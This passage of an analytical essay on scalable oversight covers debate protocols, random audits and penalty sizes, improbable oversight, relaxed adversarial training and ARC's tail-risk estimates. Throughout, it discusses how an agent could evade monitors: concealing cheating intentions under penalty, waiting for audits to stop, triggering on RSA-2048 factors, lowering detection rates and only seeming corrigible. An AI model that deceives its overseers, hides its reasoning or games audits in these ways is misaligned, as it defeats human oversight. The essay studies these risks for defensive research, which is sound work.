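Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One system, the prover, answers the question, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that a claim is true. At the start of each round, the prover predicts whether the estimator's probability for the current claim will turn out too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims. The estimator then gives probabilities for the subclaims, and the prover picks one subclaim for the next round. The prover earns a reward if the new probabilities disagree with the earlier one in the direction it predicted. For example, if the estimator gave a claim a probability of 0.5, but its probabilities for the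 subclaims imply 0.9, a prover that predicted "too low" earns 0.4 times the weight of that round. In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities.

If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will most likely pick a true one, and the estimate will be off by only 0.1. If the prover obscures the next level too, the error falls to at most 0.01, so the prover gains very little from hiding the flaw.

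The main theorem gives a bound on each side. Let d be the number of rounds, and let ρ measure how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts. On nearly all questions, an honest prover with a suitable argument can earn an average of at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

whatever the estimator does. Against any prover that answers a share p of the questions correctly, some estimator can hold the average reward to

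p/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. With ρ = 2 and three rounds, an honest prover can earn at least 0.0625, and a prover that is right 80% of the time can earn at most 0.05 plus the margin. If the margin is small enough, training will favour honest answers.

The prover must be able to answer every subquestion in a suitable argument correctly, and the argument must be stable. An argument is stable if, when each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. If reviewers overturned a random quarter of those favourable studies, the majority would disappear, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

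Security claims don't fit this condition well. "The update has no hole" is true only if every part of the update is safe. If one of ten parts, chosen at random, has a hole, each subanswer has only a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certainly wrong. That makes ρ equal to 10, the worst possible value for ten subclaims. An honest prover would then be sure of only 1/10,000 after three rounds, far too little for efficient training. If the developer set ρ lower, the honest prover would lose its guarantee. The paper suggests that someone who writes code could supply many overlapping tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any single test. That might help with ordinary bugs, but not with a hole that all the tests miss.

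The estimator's computation is also a constraint, since it grows with 2³ᑫ for q subclaims per split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but nobody can build one by the proof's method, because it makes repeated corrections that require knowing the true answers. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an estimator as good. The guarantee applies to average performance, not to every individual question.

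Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed an error in the paper's main theorem, and the July 2026 version includes their correction. The first version defined stability using conditional probabilities, while the new one uses the separate probability that each subclaim is wrong.

The theorem is an advance on the obfuscation problem because it shows that prover-estimator debate protects the judge even when the prover's argument is unstable and its subclaims are too hard to check. The protocol does this by rejecting arguments that can't be assessed, including some true ones. D might know that an update is dangerous but be able to support this only with an unstable argument, or with a trained intuition that it can't break into answerable questions. The estimator could then win the debate, and the overseer would not learn what D knew. Prover-estimator debate can therefore make an overseer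 harder to fool without making it universal.

### Would a good inspector already have solved the problem?

Yudkowsky objects that anyone who could check the steps of D's reasoning for intelligence, corrigibility and alignment could build an aligned agent directly. He calls the two tasks "literally isomorphic", meaning they are the same problem in different forms. He compares Christiano's repeated rounds of training to making an aeroplane by joining birds into larger and larger platforms. Joining birds wouldn't help engineers who don't understand flight, he argues, and engineers who do would just build the aeroplane. He also doubts that corrigible thoughts can exist without a corrigible agent to think them.

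Christiano replies that an inspector might recognise safe ways of thinking without knowing which are effective. Suppose there are a million ways to analyse an update, of which half are safe, 100 are effective, and 50 are both. An inspector who can recognise only the safe ones still has 500,000 candidates, only one in 10,000 of which is effective. Training can find the 100 effective ones but can't tell which are safe, so the inspector then has to reject the 50 that are unsafe.

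This reply refutes the claim that inspecting an agent must be as hard as building one, but it doesn't show that anyone can recognise safe steps. The division of labour works only if the inspector can reliably judge the methods that training finds, and those are the methods most likely to use concepts that people don't have. An overseer that knew everything D knows about an update could reject a dangerous one without any theory of what makes a thought corrigible. But to get that knowledge, it still needs a reporter that translates what D knows instead of predicting what people would believe.

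## Random audits, penalties and the cases they never sample

Even if an overseer could find out everything D knew about an update, it wouldn't have time to do so for every update. In the running example, D decides in one second and a thorough inspection takes an hour. A company that inspected every decision would gain little from having trained D, because the overseer could make the decisions itself in the same time. Inspecting one decision in a hundred still adds an average of 36 seconds to each.

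*Paul's research agenda FAQ* has the overseer work like a tax auditor. The overseer thoroughly examines a random sample of the distilled agent's decisions, including its justifications for them, and punishes the agent severely if it finds subversion. The agent doesn't know which decisions will be examined, so it has a reason to behave well in all of them. Zhu points out that how much companies falsify their accounts depends on how thorough and common audits are, and on how bad it is to be caught. Even someone who was 99% sure of getting away with tax evasion wouldn't try it if the punishment were terrible enough.

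### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a bad action earns D an extra reward g if nobody detects it. The overseer detects it with probability p, and D then loses g and pays a penalty P. On average, the bad action earns D

(1 − p)g − pP

more than honest work. This is negative, so that honesty pays, if

P > g(1 − p)/p

If the overseer audits 1% of decisions and an audit exposes a bad action half the time, p is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. With g = 1, the penalty has to exceed 199. The table shows what happens when audits are less effective. The last column is based on the penalty in the third column and the assumption that 1% of audits of honest decisions wrongly report subversion.

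| Bad actions that an audit detects | p | Penalty must exceed | Cost of false alarms per honest decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.005 | 199 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.0005 | 1,999 | 0.2 |
| None | 0 | No penalty is enough | – |

An honest agent pays for the weakness of the audits. At a penalty of 1,999, false alarms cost it an average of 0.2 per decision, a fifth of what a successful bad action would earn. If strange but sound updates cause most of the false alarms, D will learn to refuse them. False alarms also make bad actions relatively more attractive, because honesty no longer guarantees that D escapes the penalty. If f is the probability that an honest decision leads to a penalty, the condition becomes

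P > g(1 − p)/(p − f)

Here f is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which raises the required penalty from 199 to about 203 in the first case and from 1,999 to about 2,499 in the second. If audits flagged bad and honest decisions equally often, p would equal f and no penalty would work.

The overseer can do better by auditing some decisions more often than others. If 5% of updates affect payroll or access rights, the company could audit 16% of those and about 0.2% of the rest for the same total cost. With 50% detection, the penalty would then have to exceed only 11.5 for the sensitive updates, but about 950 for the others. This works well if the company knows which updates are sensitive. But if D finds a route to the payroll records through a printer driver, the lower audit rate for printer driver updates makes that route safer for D to use.

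The developer has to know p to set the penalty, but can't infer it from the number of detections. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016) point out in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats* that several intensities of monitoring can lead to the same number of detections. If 10,000 audits of the update agent produce five detections, 0.1% of its decisions might be bad, with audits catching half of them, or 1% might be bad, with audits catching only 5% of them. A penalty of 200 is large enough in the first case but only about a tenth of what is needed in the second. The developer can estimate the detection rate by planting bad decisions among those the overseer audits, but the estimate covers only the kinds of bad decision that somebody knows how to plant.

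The formula also treats p as fixed, but D can influence it. Sanchirico's *Detection Avoidance* similarly criticizes the theory of law enforcement for largely ignoring what offenders do to avoid getting caught. If D lowers p by a small amount Δ, its average reward from a bad action rises by Δ(g + P). Reducing the detection rate per audit from 50% to 40% raises that reward by 0.2 at a penalty of 199, and by 2 at a penalty of 1,999. A larger penalty therefore discourages bad actions but also gives D more to gain from hiding the ones it still takes.

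### Improbable oversight

Saunders's proposal, improbable oversight, applies the same arithmetic to cases where detection is extremely unlikely. The overseer receives a random piece of advice about where to look and uses it to check D's action. If the advice exposes a forbidden action, D receives a penalty inversely proportional to the probability that random advice would expose it. Saunders quotes Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that punishment has to grow as it becomes less certain.

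For the copied novel, the advice is a set of books to compare it with. In a simplified version that draws one book at random from a library of ten million, the right book comes up once in ten million tries, so the penalty has to be about ten million times the gain. In the oracle model, the advice is a random 80-bit string z, so the penalty has to be about 1.2 × 10²⁴ times the gain. In theory, a penalty that large would still make the shortcut unprofitable.

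For each forbidden action, the scheme needs at least one possible piece of advice that would expose it. It also needs an agent that correctly understands how its reward has changed. A library meets the first requirement if it holds every book D could have copied. For forbidden actions in general, Saunders suggests that the advice could either direct the overseer to particular places in a record of D's memory or be any text up to some maximum length. He notes that the set of all possible texts may include very strange ones, such as one that convinces the overseer that every safe action is forbidden.

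Saunders also found that the penalty can distort the choices of an agent that means no harm. D may not know whether its essay resembles a book it has never read. An essay on Shakespeare might accidentally resemble 500 books in the library, while an essay on an obscure blog post might resemble only one. With a fixed penalty of ten million, the expected penalty is 500 for the first essay and 1 for the second, so D writes about the blog post even if people would much rather read about Shakespeare. For the same reason, D prefers actions that would be hard to detect if they turned out to be forbidden.

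Saunders's remedy is to divide the penalty by each action's probability of detection. Both essays then have an expected penalty of 1 if they turn out to be copies, and D has no reason to prefer the less detectable one. This requires knowing that probability, which he calls unrealistic, but a lower estimate would still deter known offences. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that if D expects the overseer to mistake its original book for a rare and heavily punished kind of plagiarism, it may do better to copy something obvious and incur the smaller penalty. The reply in Saunders's discussion is that D would do better still by writing nothing, and that obvious plagiarism is a much better problem than a silent failure.

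### What D learns from a penalty it rarely receives

Zhu describes D as too scared of an audit to try anything. That assumes D can foresee audits and weigh their consequences, but ordinary reinforcement learning changes D according to the rewards it actually receives. With a penalty of 199 and an audit probability p of 0.005, D on average earns 1 from each of 199 bad actions out of 200 and loses 199 on the other. There is a 61% chance that its first 100 bad actions all go unpunished, in which case training reinforces every one of them.

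The same commenter estimated how long the lesson takes. To learn an action's average reward to within ε, an agent needs about

Var(R)/ε²

examples, where Var(R) measures how much the reward R varies from one attempt to the next. For the bad action above, Var(R) is 199, so learning the average to within 0.1 takes about 20,000 attempts. With a p of 0.0005 and a penalty of 1,999, it takes about 200,000. If the right advice comes up less than once in a billion times, it will probably never appear in training, and D will turn out exactly as it would have without the penalty.

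The reply was that a sufficiently intelligent agent never needs to experience the penalty, because it can calculate the expected reward. The developer could help by letting D ask what the overseer would conclude from a particular piece of advice. The commenter answered that an agent trained by reinforcement gets its goals from training, so the penalty has to appear there in some form before D will care about it. A developer could also write examples of plagiarism and subtract the average penalty from the reward for each, so that D receives a small, steady signal instead of a rare, enormous one. This should work for the kinds of plagiarism in the examples, but D might learn to avoid only those kinds, and the audits were meant to deter actions that nobody had thought of.

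An agent that does foresee audits can also foresee when they will stop. The penalty is a number that training uses to adjust D's network, so after training ends, a bad action no longer changes the network. Continuing the audits while D is in use would help, since the company could retrain D or switch it off after catching a bad action. But Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes a model that has acquired some other objective and behaves well so that training won't alter it. Raising the penalty only gives such an agent a stronger reason to wait until the audits stop before acting on that objective.

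### Penalties that teach concealment

If the overseer penalises D for reasoning about how to hide a security hole, training can remove the intention or make it harder to see, and either change stops the penalties. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, and reported that it often kept cheating but hid the intention.

Copies of A are also machine learning systems and have their own weaknesses. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from FAR.AI, observes that even superhuman game-playing programs are highly vulnerable to an opponent that searches for their weaknesses. It argues that this matters most when one system supplies the training signal for another, because the system in training is then more likely to exploit its overseer. D can do this without planning to, like the agent that learned by accident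 to hide attacks.

The share of agents with undetected flaws can depend heavily on how the developer responds to the inspectors' findings. Suppose that out of 1,000 trained agents, 900 are sound, 90 have a flaw the inspectors can see, and 10 have one they can't. If the developer discards the 90, then 10 of the remaining 910 agents are flawed, or about 1.1%. If the developer instead retrains the 90 until the inspectors stop objecting, and a third of them learn to conceal the flaw, then 40 of the 1,000 agents are flawed, or 4%, and the inspectors can't find any of them. Developers are still tempted to retrain because it removes the flaw from the other 60 agents and avoids starting again.

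Christiano warns that many generations of selection might remove the failures that people can understand and leave the ones they can't. He would train against inspection results only if he had a great deal of faith in the tools. A developer with any doubts should treat the discovery of one potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project. A developer can also keep one method of inspection out of training and use it only to check the finished agent. For example, if the overseer rewards D for its written reasoning, a probe that never affected any reward gives more independent evidence. The probe's evidence becomes less independent each time the developer changes D in response to it.

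### Failures that occur only outside the sample

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes low-stakes from high-stakes settings. In a low-stakes setting no single action is catastrophic, so good average performance is enough. Random audits suit this setting. If D installs slightly inferior updates, audits will probably reveal the pattern before the losses add up. But a single update that lets an outsider copy all the payroll records would be catastrophic, even if D had handled the previous ten thousand correctly.

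Hubinger calculates how much reassurance a clean record gives. He assumes that D's failures are random and that cases in use come from the same distribution as cases in training. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand and D has behaved acceptably n times, the probability of at least one failure in the next m decisions is

m/(m + n + 1)

After a million clean decisions, the next 10,000 carry a risk of about 1%. But the count of clean decisions should include only those the overseer has checked. If the overseer audited 1% of the million, the count is 10,000 and the risk is about 50%, even if the audits never miss anything. Hubinger adds that the risk falls steeply if a catastrophe takes more than one failure. If a single failure has a 1% chance, two have roughly a 0.01% chance, so a company that could survive one bad update would be much safer.

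A deceptive agent that can't distinguish training from use might misbehave at random and hope that its one bad action comes after training. If it misbehaves at the rate most likely to achieve this, the risk is m/(m + n), almost the same as before. This calculation fails if D can tell training from use. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes a model that behaves badly only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has yet factored. No tester can produce such an input, but somebody may eventually publish the factors. A future date would work almost as well as a trigger. These cases never occur in the audit sample, so p is zero for them.

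Random audits would also miss the danger in Zhu's imagined agent, which reserves 1% of its thinking for a treacherous turn. An audit of any one action finds an honest decision, because the 1% has so far always concluded that it should wait. Zhu asked Christiano whether training would eliminate the 1% anyway, since an agent that devoted all its thinking to the task should get slightly more reward. Christiano doesn't think this alone makes bad behavior unlikely, but he thinks other techniques could exploit it, for example by adding pressure in training against any computation that doesn't contribute to the task. His test is whether people can find a problematic input before the agent encounters it in use. Sampling more of the same cases gives a developer no better chance of finding that input than ordinary use does, so finding it has to be easier in some way than it is for the agent to recognise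 a chance to turn.

### Three techniques for the worst case

In 2018, Christiano described three approaches to this problem. He hoped to rule out only malign failures, in which D applies its intelligence to something harmful, because ordinary incompetence is harder to prevent and usually less dangerous. He also assumed that the amplified overseer could recognise a catastrophic action.

The most familiar approach is adversarial training, the red-teaming already used in distillation. The red team, or adversary, may miss some failures however long it searches for bad inputs. As an example, Christiano supposes that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A year of searching would then find about 24 failures, and a world that tried a thousand times as many situations would run into about ten more. The developer can give the adversary an advantage by letting it share D's weights and activations.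 If 1% of D's network can recognise an opportunity for a treacherous turn, the adversary might use that 1% to construct one. The developer can also accept weaker evidence, such as an input on which D starts a harmful scheme and doesn't immediately abandon it.

A verifier tries to prove that no input leads to bad behavior. It might calculate what D could do on any update whose measurements lie within certain ranges, instead of running D on one update at a time. Such calculations are difficult for large networks, and they also need a precise specification of bad behavior, which Christiano regards as the more serious obstacle. The developer could use a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the specification. The proof would then show only that D never does anything this model would classify as catastrophic. If the previous round produced a trusted model, the developer could build the next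 specification from it. A critic objected that most verification methods evaluate the specification an enormous number of times, which is impractical when each evaluation is slow. Christiano replied that a specification somewhat slower than D would only somewhat increase the computation needed for verification, and that the increase might be small if the property is easy to satisfy and D's main task is hard.

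Transparency, the remaining approach, uses the tools for reading D's cognition to find the conditions under which D would fail. It relies on Christiano's argument that a treacherous turn must use parts of the network that also do useful work in training. In his example, aliens breed humans to solve mathematics problems and test them only by their answers. The humans always cooperate. If the aliens could read their thoughts, they might find that the humans solve problems only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a way to escape. This conditional thought is present during every test, although the behaviour it would cause never appears. An inspector might still not recognise such a thought in D, and Christiano calls the argument extremely subtle.

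### Relaxed adversarial training

Hubinger's proposal combines parts of all three. The adversary only has to describe a class of inputs, called a pseudo-input, rather than produce an input that makes D misbehave. The overseer then judges whether D would be unacceptable on inputs of that class. For example, the adversary can describe "an update that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors.

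Following Christiano, Hubinger looks for a standard of "acceptable" behavior with two properties. If D always meets the standard and also earns a high average reward, people can be satisfied with it. And requiring D to meet the standard on every input shouldn't make training much harder. Honest mistakes and doing nothing useful are both acceptable. For example, an update agent behaves acceptably if it wrongly rejects a safe update, but not if it knowingly installs a security hole. Corrigibility, honesty and myopia are candidates for the standard.

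In the simplest version, the overseer acts as an adversary. It names a pseudo-input, a description of possible inputs, on which D is especially likely to recommend an unacceptable action, then judges whether D is unacceptable on that pseudo-input. D's loss, the quantity that training reduces, is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Without some restriction, the adversary could name "inputs that would make D want to kill everyone", and no agent could avoid the penalty. Christiano therefore wanted to allow only pseudo-inputs on which an agent can easily enough behave acceptably, while still making it easy for the adversary to find one on which D is unacceptable, if any exist.

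Hubinger replaces this restriction with probabilities. Let α be the adversary's description and x an input that D meets in use. The loss becomes

L = P(α applies to x) × P(D is unacceptable on x | α applies to x)

and the overseer estimates both probabilities. Suppose the adversary proposes "an update that arrives after the company has closed its security department". The overseer thinks 2% of future updates will fit this description and gives D a 30% chance of behaving unacceptably on them, so the loss is 0.006. If it gives updates containing the factors of RSA-2048 a probability of one in 10,000 and D a 90% chance of misbehaving on them, the loss for that description is only 0.00009. The adversary does better with the first. Training then changes D to reduce the 0.006, although nobody has built an example of either kind of update. The loss measures the whole risk only if the description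 covers all the cases in which D would fail. If D has a hundred rare, unrelated triggers and the adversary describes one, the other 99 don't contribute to the loss until it describes them too.

The 30% may represent ignorance instead of evidence against D. Hubinger wants the overseer to be uncertain by default, so that an opaque D has a high loss, which it can lower only by becoming transparent enough for the overseer to rule out bad behavior. This makes part of the overseer's job easier, because it only has to avoid becoming wrongly confident that D is acceptable, not prove that D is unacceptable. But there must also be a version of D that performs well, isn't too hard to find in training, and can convince a sceptical overseer that it is safe. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition. If no method can make a capable agent that transparent, he sees little chance of the proposal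 working as it stands.

A commenter pointed out that training D to reduce the overseer's estimate of unacceptability means training D against its judge, a problem that also affects audits. D might become acceptable, or it might only get better at looking acceptable, which would be harder to detect than if nobody had trained against the judge. Hubinger agrees that this is one of the main concerns, but replies that the judge only has to work before D becomes deceptive. Until then, D isn't trying to trick anyone, and the remaining danger is overfitting, in which training exploits accidental errors in the judge's verdicts. He thinks developers can solve that if the judge checks something simple that rules out deception, such as myopia.

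In later work on what makes a good acceptability standard, Hubinger explains how this could protect D's training. The standard should be stricter than safety requires, so that a buffer of harmless but unacceptable agents lies between the acceptable agents and the deceptive ones. If the standard is myopia, D would stop being myopic before it became deceptive, and the overseer would notice while D was still honest, so training would push it back. This fails if a single training step can carry D across the buffer, or if the training signal inside the buffer points the wrong way. Hubinger also warns against waiting until the overseer detects deception itself. By then the easiest way to reduce the loss may be to deceive the overseer better, and the overseer couldn't tell whether training had fixed the problem or made it undetectable.

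His reply to the commenter is sound but incomplete, because the overseer still has to judge how wide the buffer is. Early in training, an unskilled agent might reveal every attempt at deception, which would make the buffer seem wide. A more capable agent might conceal its first attempt, and the overseer would have no warning that the buffer had disappeared.

### Attempts to make rare failures rarer

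Ziegler and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research tested ordinary adversarial training on a small problem with the same structure. A language model received three sentences of a story and had to add another in which no one was injured. A separate classifier with about 300 million parameters rejected continuations that seemed to describe an injury. Injuries stood in for catastrophes, and the researchers aimed to let almost none through. The adversaries included unaided people, an automatic paraphraser, and people with a tool that helped them rewrite a passage until the classifier missed the injury.

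About 2.5% of the original continuations contained an injury. A classifier with a strict threshold reduced this to about 0.003% before any adversarial training. To find one failure, a developer would have had to check about 30,000 random continuations, for about $10,000. A contractor using the tool found one in 13 minutes, for about $8. A system can therefore look almost perfect on a random sample and still fail quickly against someone trying to defeat it. The comparison overstates the tool's benefit, since people can also search deliberately without it, and a later experiment found that it made them only about twice as fast.

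After the classifier was trained on several thousand adversarial examples, contractors took 26 minutes to defeat it instead of 13. Its failure rate on random continuations was 0.002%, too close to the earlier figure to count as an improvement. Its strict threshold rejected more than half of all continuations, although human raters found the stories almost as good as before. Redwood later said that its first announcement had been too positive for weak results. Thirteen doublings would turn 13 minutes into roughly a working year, but one reader suspected that the first doubling took much less work than later ones would. Redwood expected larger models to learn more from each example, and its classifier was small even for 2022. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what adversarial training could do for a current model. It also did not involve an agent that recognised tests and waited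 for them to end.

More recent approaches try to avoid the need for a bad input. In latent adversarial training, the adversary alters D's activations directly, so it doesn't have to factor RSA-2048 if it can put D's network into the state that seeing the factors would cause. The developer then trains D to behave acceptably in that state. The adversary still has to find alterations that correspond to something D could encounter, and this may get harder as D becomes more complex.

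The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes calculating the probability of a catastrophic action from the structure of the network. Suppose a detector calls an action catastrophic only if 20 of its features are all extreme at once, and each feature is extreme for one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Random testing would almost certainly never find an example, but the probability can still be calculated. The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the features were always extreme together, the probability would be 1 in 100, so a useful method has to discover how the features are connected inside D.

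One version tracks a whole distribution of inputs through the network. It approximates the activations at one layer with a multidimensional bell curve, uses that curve to fit another to the next layer, and continues until it reaches the detector's output. A developer could choose the input distribution that makes the estimated risk highest and train D to lower it. D would then receive a signal about the risk at every step, even when no rare penalty occurs.

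ARC expects its methods to serve as a form of relaxed adversarial training, and it doesn't think its estimates of the probability of catastrophe have to be precise. A deceptive agent that almost always recognises a test will occasionally make a mistake, so its probability of catastrophe should be much higher than a harmless agent's, even if both are tiny. In experiments so far, ARC's methods have not done better than importance sampling, a standard technique that draws rare cases more often than they occur and corrects for it afterwards. ARC also doesn't yet know how to build the detector these estimates depend on, which would have to catch a reasonable share of real catastrophes and almost never flag a useful agent.

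## Whether trust carries over from one round to the next

If D passes inspection, copies of it take A's place in the next round, and the human uses them to judge an even stronger agent. A hidden flaw in the update agent could therefore do harm twice, first when it approves a bad update and again when its copies inspect their successor.

The case for trusting the whole sequence is an argument by induction. People can check the first agent directly because it is deliberately limited. If A is trustworthy at the start of a later round, the overseer built from A is trustworthy too. That overseer is also stronger than D, so it catches any bad reasoning in D before D goes into use. D is then trustworthy and can serve as the next A. If this step works in every round, every later agent is as trustworthy as the first.

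*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* writes the sequence as

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

where H is the human, who takes part in every round. The argument then depends on amplification preserving alignment, and on at least some human experts being able to keep amplifying until the system is as capable as they want. The article has no real objection to distillation, since whether it works is mostly a matter for experiment, but it notes that distillation may add small errors.

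Zhu expects D's good behavior to come from its own training rather than from copying A. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, he answers the worry that details will be lost over a hundred rounds by pointing out that every agent gets the same training as the first. The overseer rewards actions it approves of and punishes subversive thoughts, so a detail lost in one round can come back in the next. But most of the overseer consists of copies of the previous agent, so a flaw in that agent can affect the rewards its successor receives.

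### Whether the overseer stays ahead

Zhu compares a round to taking two steps forward and one step back. Amplification makes A much stronger, and distillation gives up part of the gain, which leaves the agents in the order

A < D < Amplifyᴴ(A)

The overseer isn't guaranteed to stay more capable than the distilled agent, D. Training D to imitate the team gives it little incentive to surpass the team, because it earns no reward for doing better. Training on approval keeps improving D as long as D can find actions that the overseer rates more highly, and D may find them by methods the team would never have tried. To keep the overseer ahead of D, the developer has to stop training early enough or give the overseer more time and more copies of the predecessor, A.

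The overseer could need much more time. Zhu argues that a weaker thinker can match a stronger one by thinking for longer, and that long enough reflection can reach almost any insight. As an example, he supposes that someone with an IQ of 140 could make as much progress in 100 years as someone with an IQ of 160 makes in one. At that rate, an overseer would need 100 times D's thinking time to keep up with an agent one such step above A, and 10,000 times for an agent two steps above. Zhu made the figures up, but if the time needed rises at all steeply with the agent's ability, one unexpectedly successful round of distillation could use up the overseer's whole advantage.

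A developer can check the order by giving D and the overseer the same set of updates with known security holes. The invented results below show why a good score for the overseer would not be enough.

| Kind of hole | Share of all holes | D finds | Overseer finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 80% | 98% |
| Marked only by an odd pattern | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| All | 100% | 78% | 89% |

The overseer is clearly better overall. But if D and the overseer make mistakes independently, D recognises and the overseer misses 54% of the odd-pattern holes. An agent looking for a hole to leave open would choose one of those. Zhu writes that the amplified agent has enough power to evaluate every aspect of the thinking behind a subversive plan, but that requires a universal overseer, not just a stronger one.

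### Two guarantees and a proposed third

Christiano wants two guarantees to hold in every round. The performance guarantee is that the agent does well on average at the tasks it receives. The control guarantee is that it never engages in incorrigible optimization, meaning it never pursues an end in a way that takes control away from the human. An occasional poor verdict on an update is compatible with both, but a single deliberate attempt to escape supervision would break the control guarantee.

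A commenter on Zhu's FAQ argued that the induction doesn't work with these two guarantees alone. An overseer could satisfy both, by doing well on average and never doing anything incorrigible itself, but still have trouble recognising some obscure kind of incorrigible optimization in others. If distillation happens to produce that kind of optimization in D, the overseer approves D anyway, and D violates the control guarantee.

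The commenter therefore proposed a third guarantee, that the overseer can detect when an agent produced in a later round violates the control guarantee or lacks this same ability to detect problems. The second requirement is needed because D will inspect its own successor. If D were harmless but unable to recognise a harmful successor, it would pass a test for bad behavior, and the argument would fail one round later.

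Christiano replied that the guarantee of good average performance can protect people against D's worst case if detecting harmful behavior is one of the tasks it covers. Perhaps half of the overseer's work would be looking for inputs on which the current agent behaves harmfully. An overseer that does this well on average will usually find such an input if there is one, and the developer can repeat the search. If each search misses a flaw 10% of the time, and the misses are independent, three searches will all miss it one time in a thousand.

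The commenter objected that an overseer could do well on average over all possible agents and fail on the one it really has to judge. Christiano answered that the average covers no imaginary agents. The overseer faces the current agent again and again, and learns as it goes. He relied on results about online learning, in which a learner gets a continuing series of tasks. For any long series of tasks S, and any method M from the set that the learner can compete with,

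average performance of A on S > average performance of M on S − ε

where ε is a small number. If some such method can find the flaws in D, then A will eventually find them about as well.

This deals with the objection, but it has several limitations. A could fail a thousand times in a row before it succeeded, and Christiano accepted that a developer would then need 1,001 attempts to be sure of one success. The developer also grades only a sample of A's answers, and grading 1% of them makes the limit on total mistakes a hundred times higher than grading all of them would. The grades come from the amplified system, so if that system can't recognise a harmful action, it may record a failed search as a clean result.

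The formula also compares A only with methods that A could learn. If D changes until no such method can find its flaws, A can satisfy the formula without finding any. Christiano acknowledged that anyone who designs a test for the worst case must also argue that the overseer's part in it isn't too hard. The guarantee also covers only the tasks in the series. After training, an agent could perform arbitrarily badly until it receives corrective data, which could come too late to prevent a catastrophe. He suggested freezing an agent that seems sound and testing it for much longer before anyone uses it.

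Later rounds may also bring questions unlike any the human has answered, and bring them faster than the human can respond. Christiano hoped to break every question into pieces simple enough that the human's training would still apply, or to remove the human from the process. He put the chance of achieving one or the other at better than even, if the method works at all.

Another commenter doubted that the two guarantees would be enough even if they held. An average treats decisions separately, but one wrong character can ruin an otherwise good program. Voting among copies protects against a few scattered mistakes but not against a false belief that spoils many decisions at once. Christiano would leave such connections between decisions to the overseer, which can penalise a first mistake according to the trouble it is likely to cause later.

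### A small risk in every round

Suppose that each round has a 1% chance of letting a serious defect through. If the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one such defect in 100 rounds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To keep the total at 1%, the developer would have to reduce the risk in each round to about 0.01%.

But the rounds are not independent, because each overseer is built from the agent before it. If the main danger is that the people in charge have misunderstood what to look for, they will probably get every round right or every round wrong, and the total risk may be far below 63%. If a defective agent is also a worse inspector, the first defect makes later ones more likely. A sound inspection in a later round could also catch and remove a defect that an earlier one missed.

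The table below includes this last possibility. A sound agent has a 1% chance of producing a defective successor. A defective agent has some chance of producing a sound one, because the human, or the assistants with their remaining good judgment, may notice the problem.

| Chance per round of repairing a defect | Chance that the agent is defective after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| 1% | 43% |
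| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |

With a 50% chance of repair each round, the risk hardly changes after the first few rounds, so a long sequence is about as safe as a short one. Repair would still take two rounds on average, and a defective agent could do damage in that time.

### Whether corrigible agents correct their own errors

Zhu imagines an overseer who delegates to a well-meaning assistant, who delegates to another, and so on for a hundred layers. By default, the last assistant has a badly distorted idea of what the overseer cares about. Christiano therefore wants to pass down corrigibility rather than alignment alone. Zhu describes corrigibility as alignment together with extreme caution about whether the agent is aligned and cautious enough. A corrigible agent asks the overseer when it is unsure what people would approve of.

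Christiano has two intuitions about why corrigibility should survive repeated training. The first is that it has a simple core, much simpler than human values as a whole, which people could easily give to a powerful AI system. The second is that it is robust, because a somewhat corrigible agent wants to become more corrigible. For example, an update agent that worries about missing security holes would want to know which holes it misses, and learning this would make it more careful. In terms of the table, he expects a high chance of repair.

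Zhu offers a comparison with people who care deeply about the truth. They know they have biases and try to remove them, so their beliefs tend to become more accurate, and people who start with very different opinions tend to end up with similar ones. Once someone cares enough, the process continues by itself. The comparison makes the idea plausible for honest mistakes, but the process still depends on reliable judgment, and an overseer's concern about errors doesn't enable it to read D's activations. Zhu also says that a corrigible overseer whose evaluations are unreliable can't ensure that the distilled agent is corrigible.

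In a comment on his own FAQ, Zhu raised a more serious doubt. He suspected that many different agents would drift towards *seeming* corrigible until they could carry out a treacherous turn, and that far fewer would drift towards true corrigibility. Both states could be stable under training. When the overseer corrects a visible fault, a truly corrigible agent improves, but one that only seems corrigible becomes harder to detect. Zhu thought things might be fine if the overseer could robustly detect incorrigible thinking in D.

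Even a small share of defects that resist repair would make a large difference. Suppose again that 1% of rounds introduce a defect, that later rounds repair ordinary defects half the time, and that one defect in ten hides itself so well that nobody ever repairs it. After 100 rounds, there is a chance of about 2% that an ordinary defect is present. The chance that a hidden one has entered is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

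Hidden defects are only a tenth of the total but account for most of the risk. Self-correction can leave fewer defects for the overseer to find, but the overseer still has to inspect for the ones that matter most.

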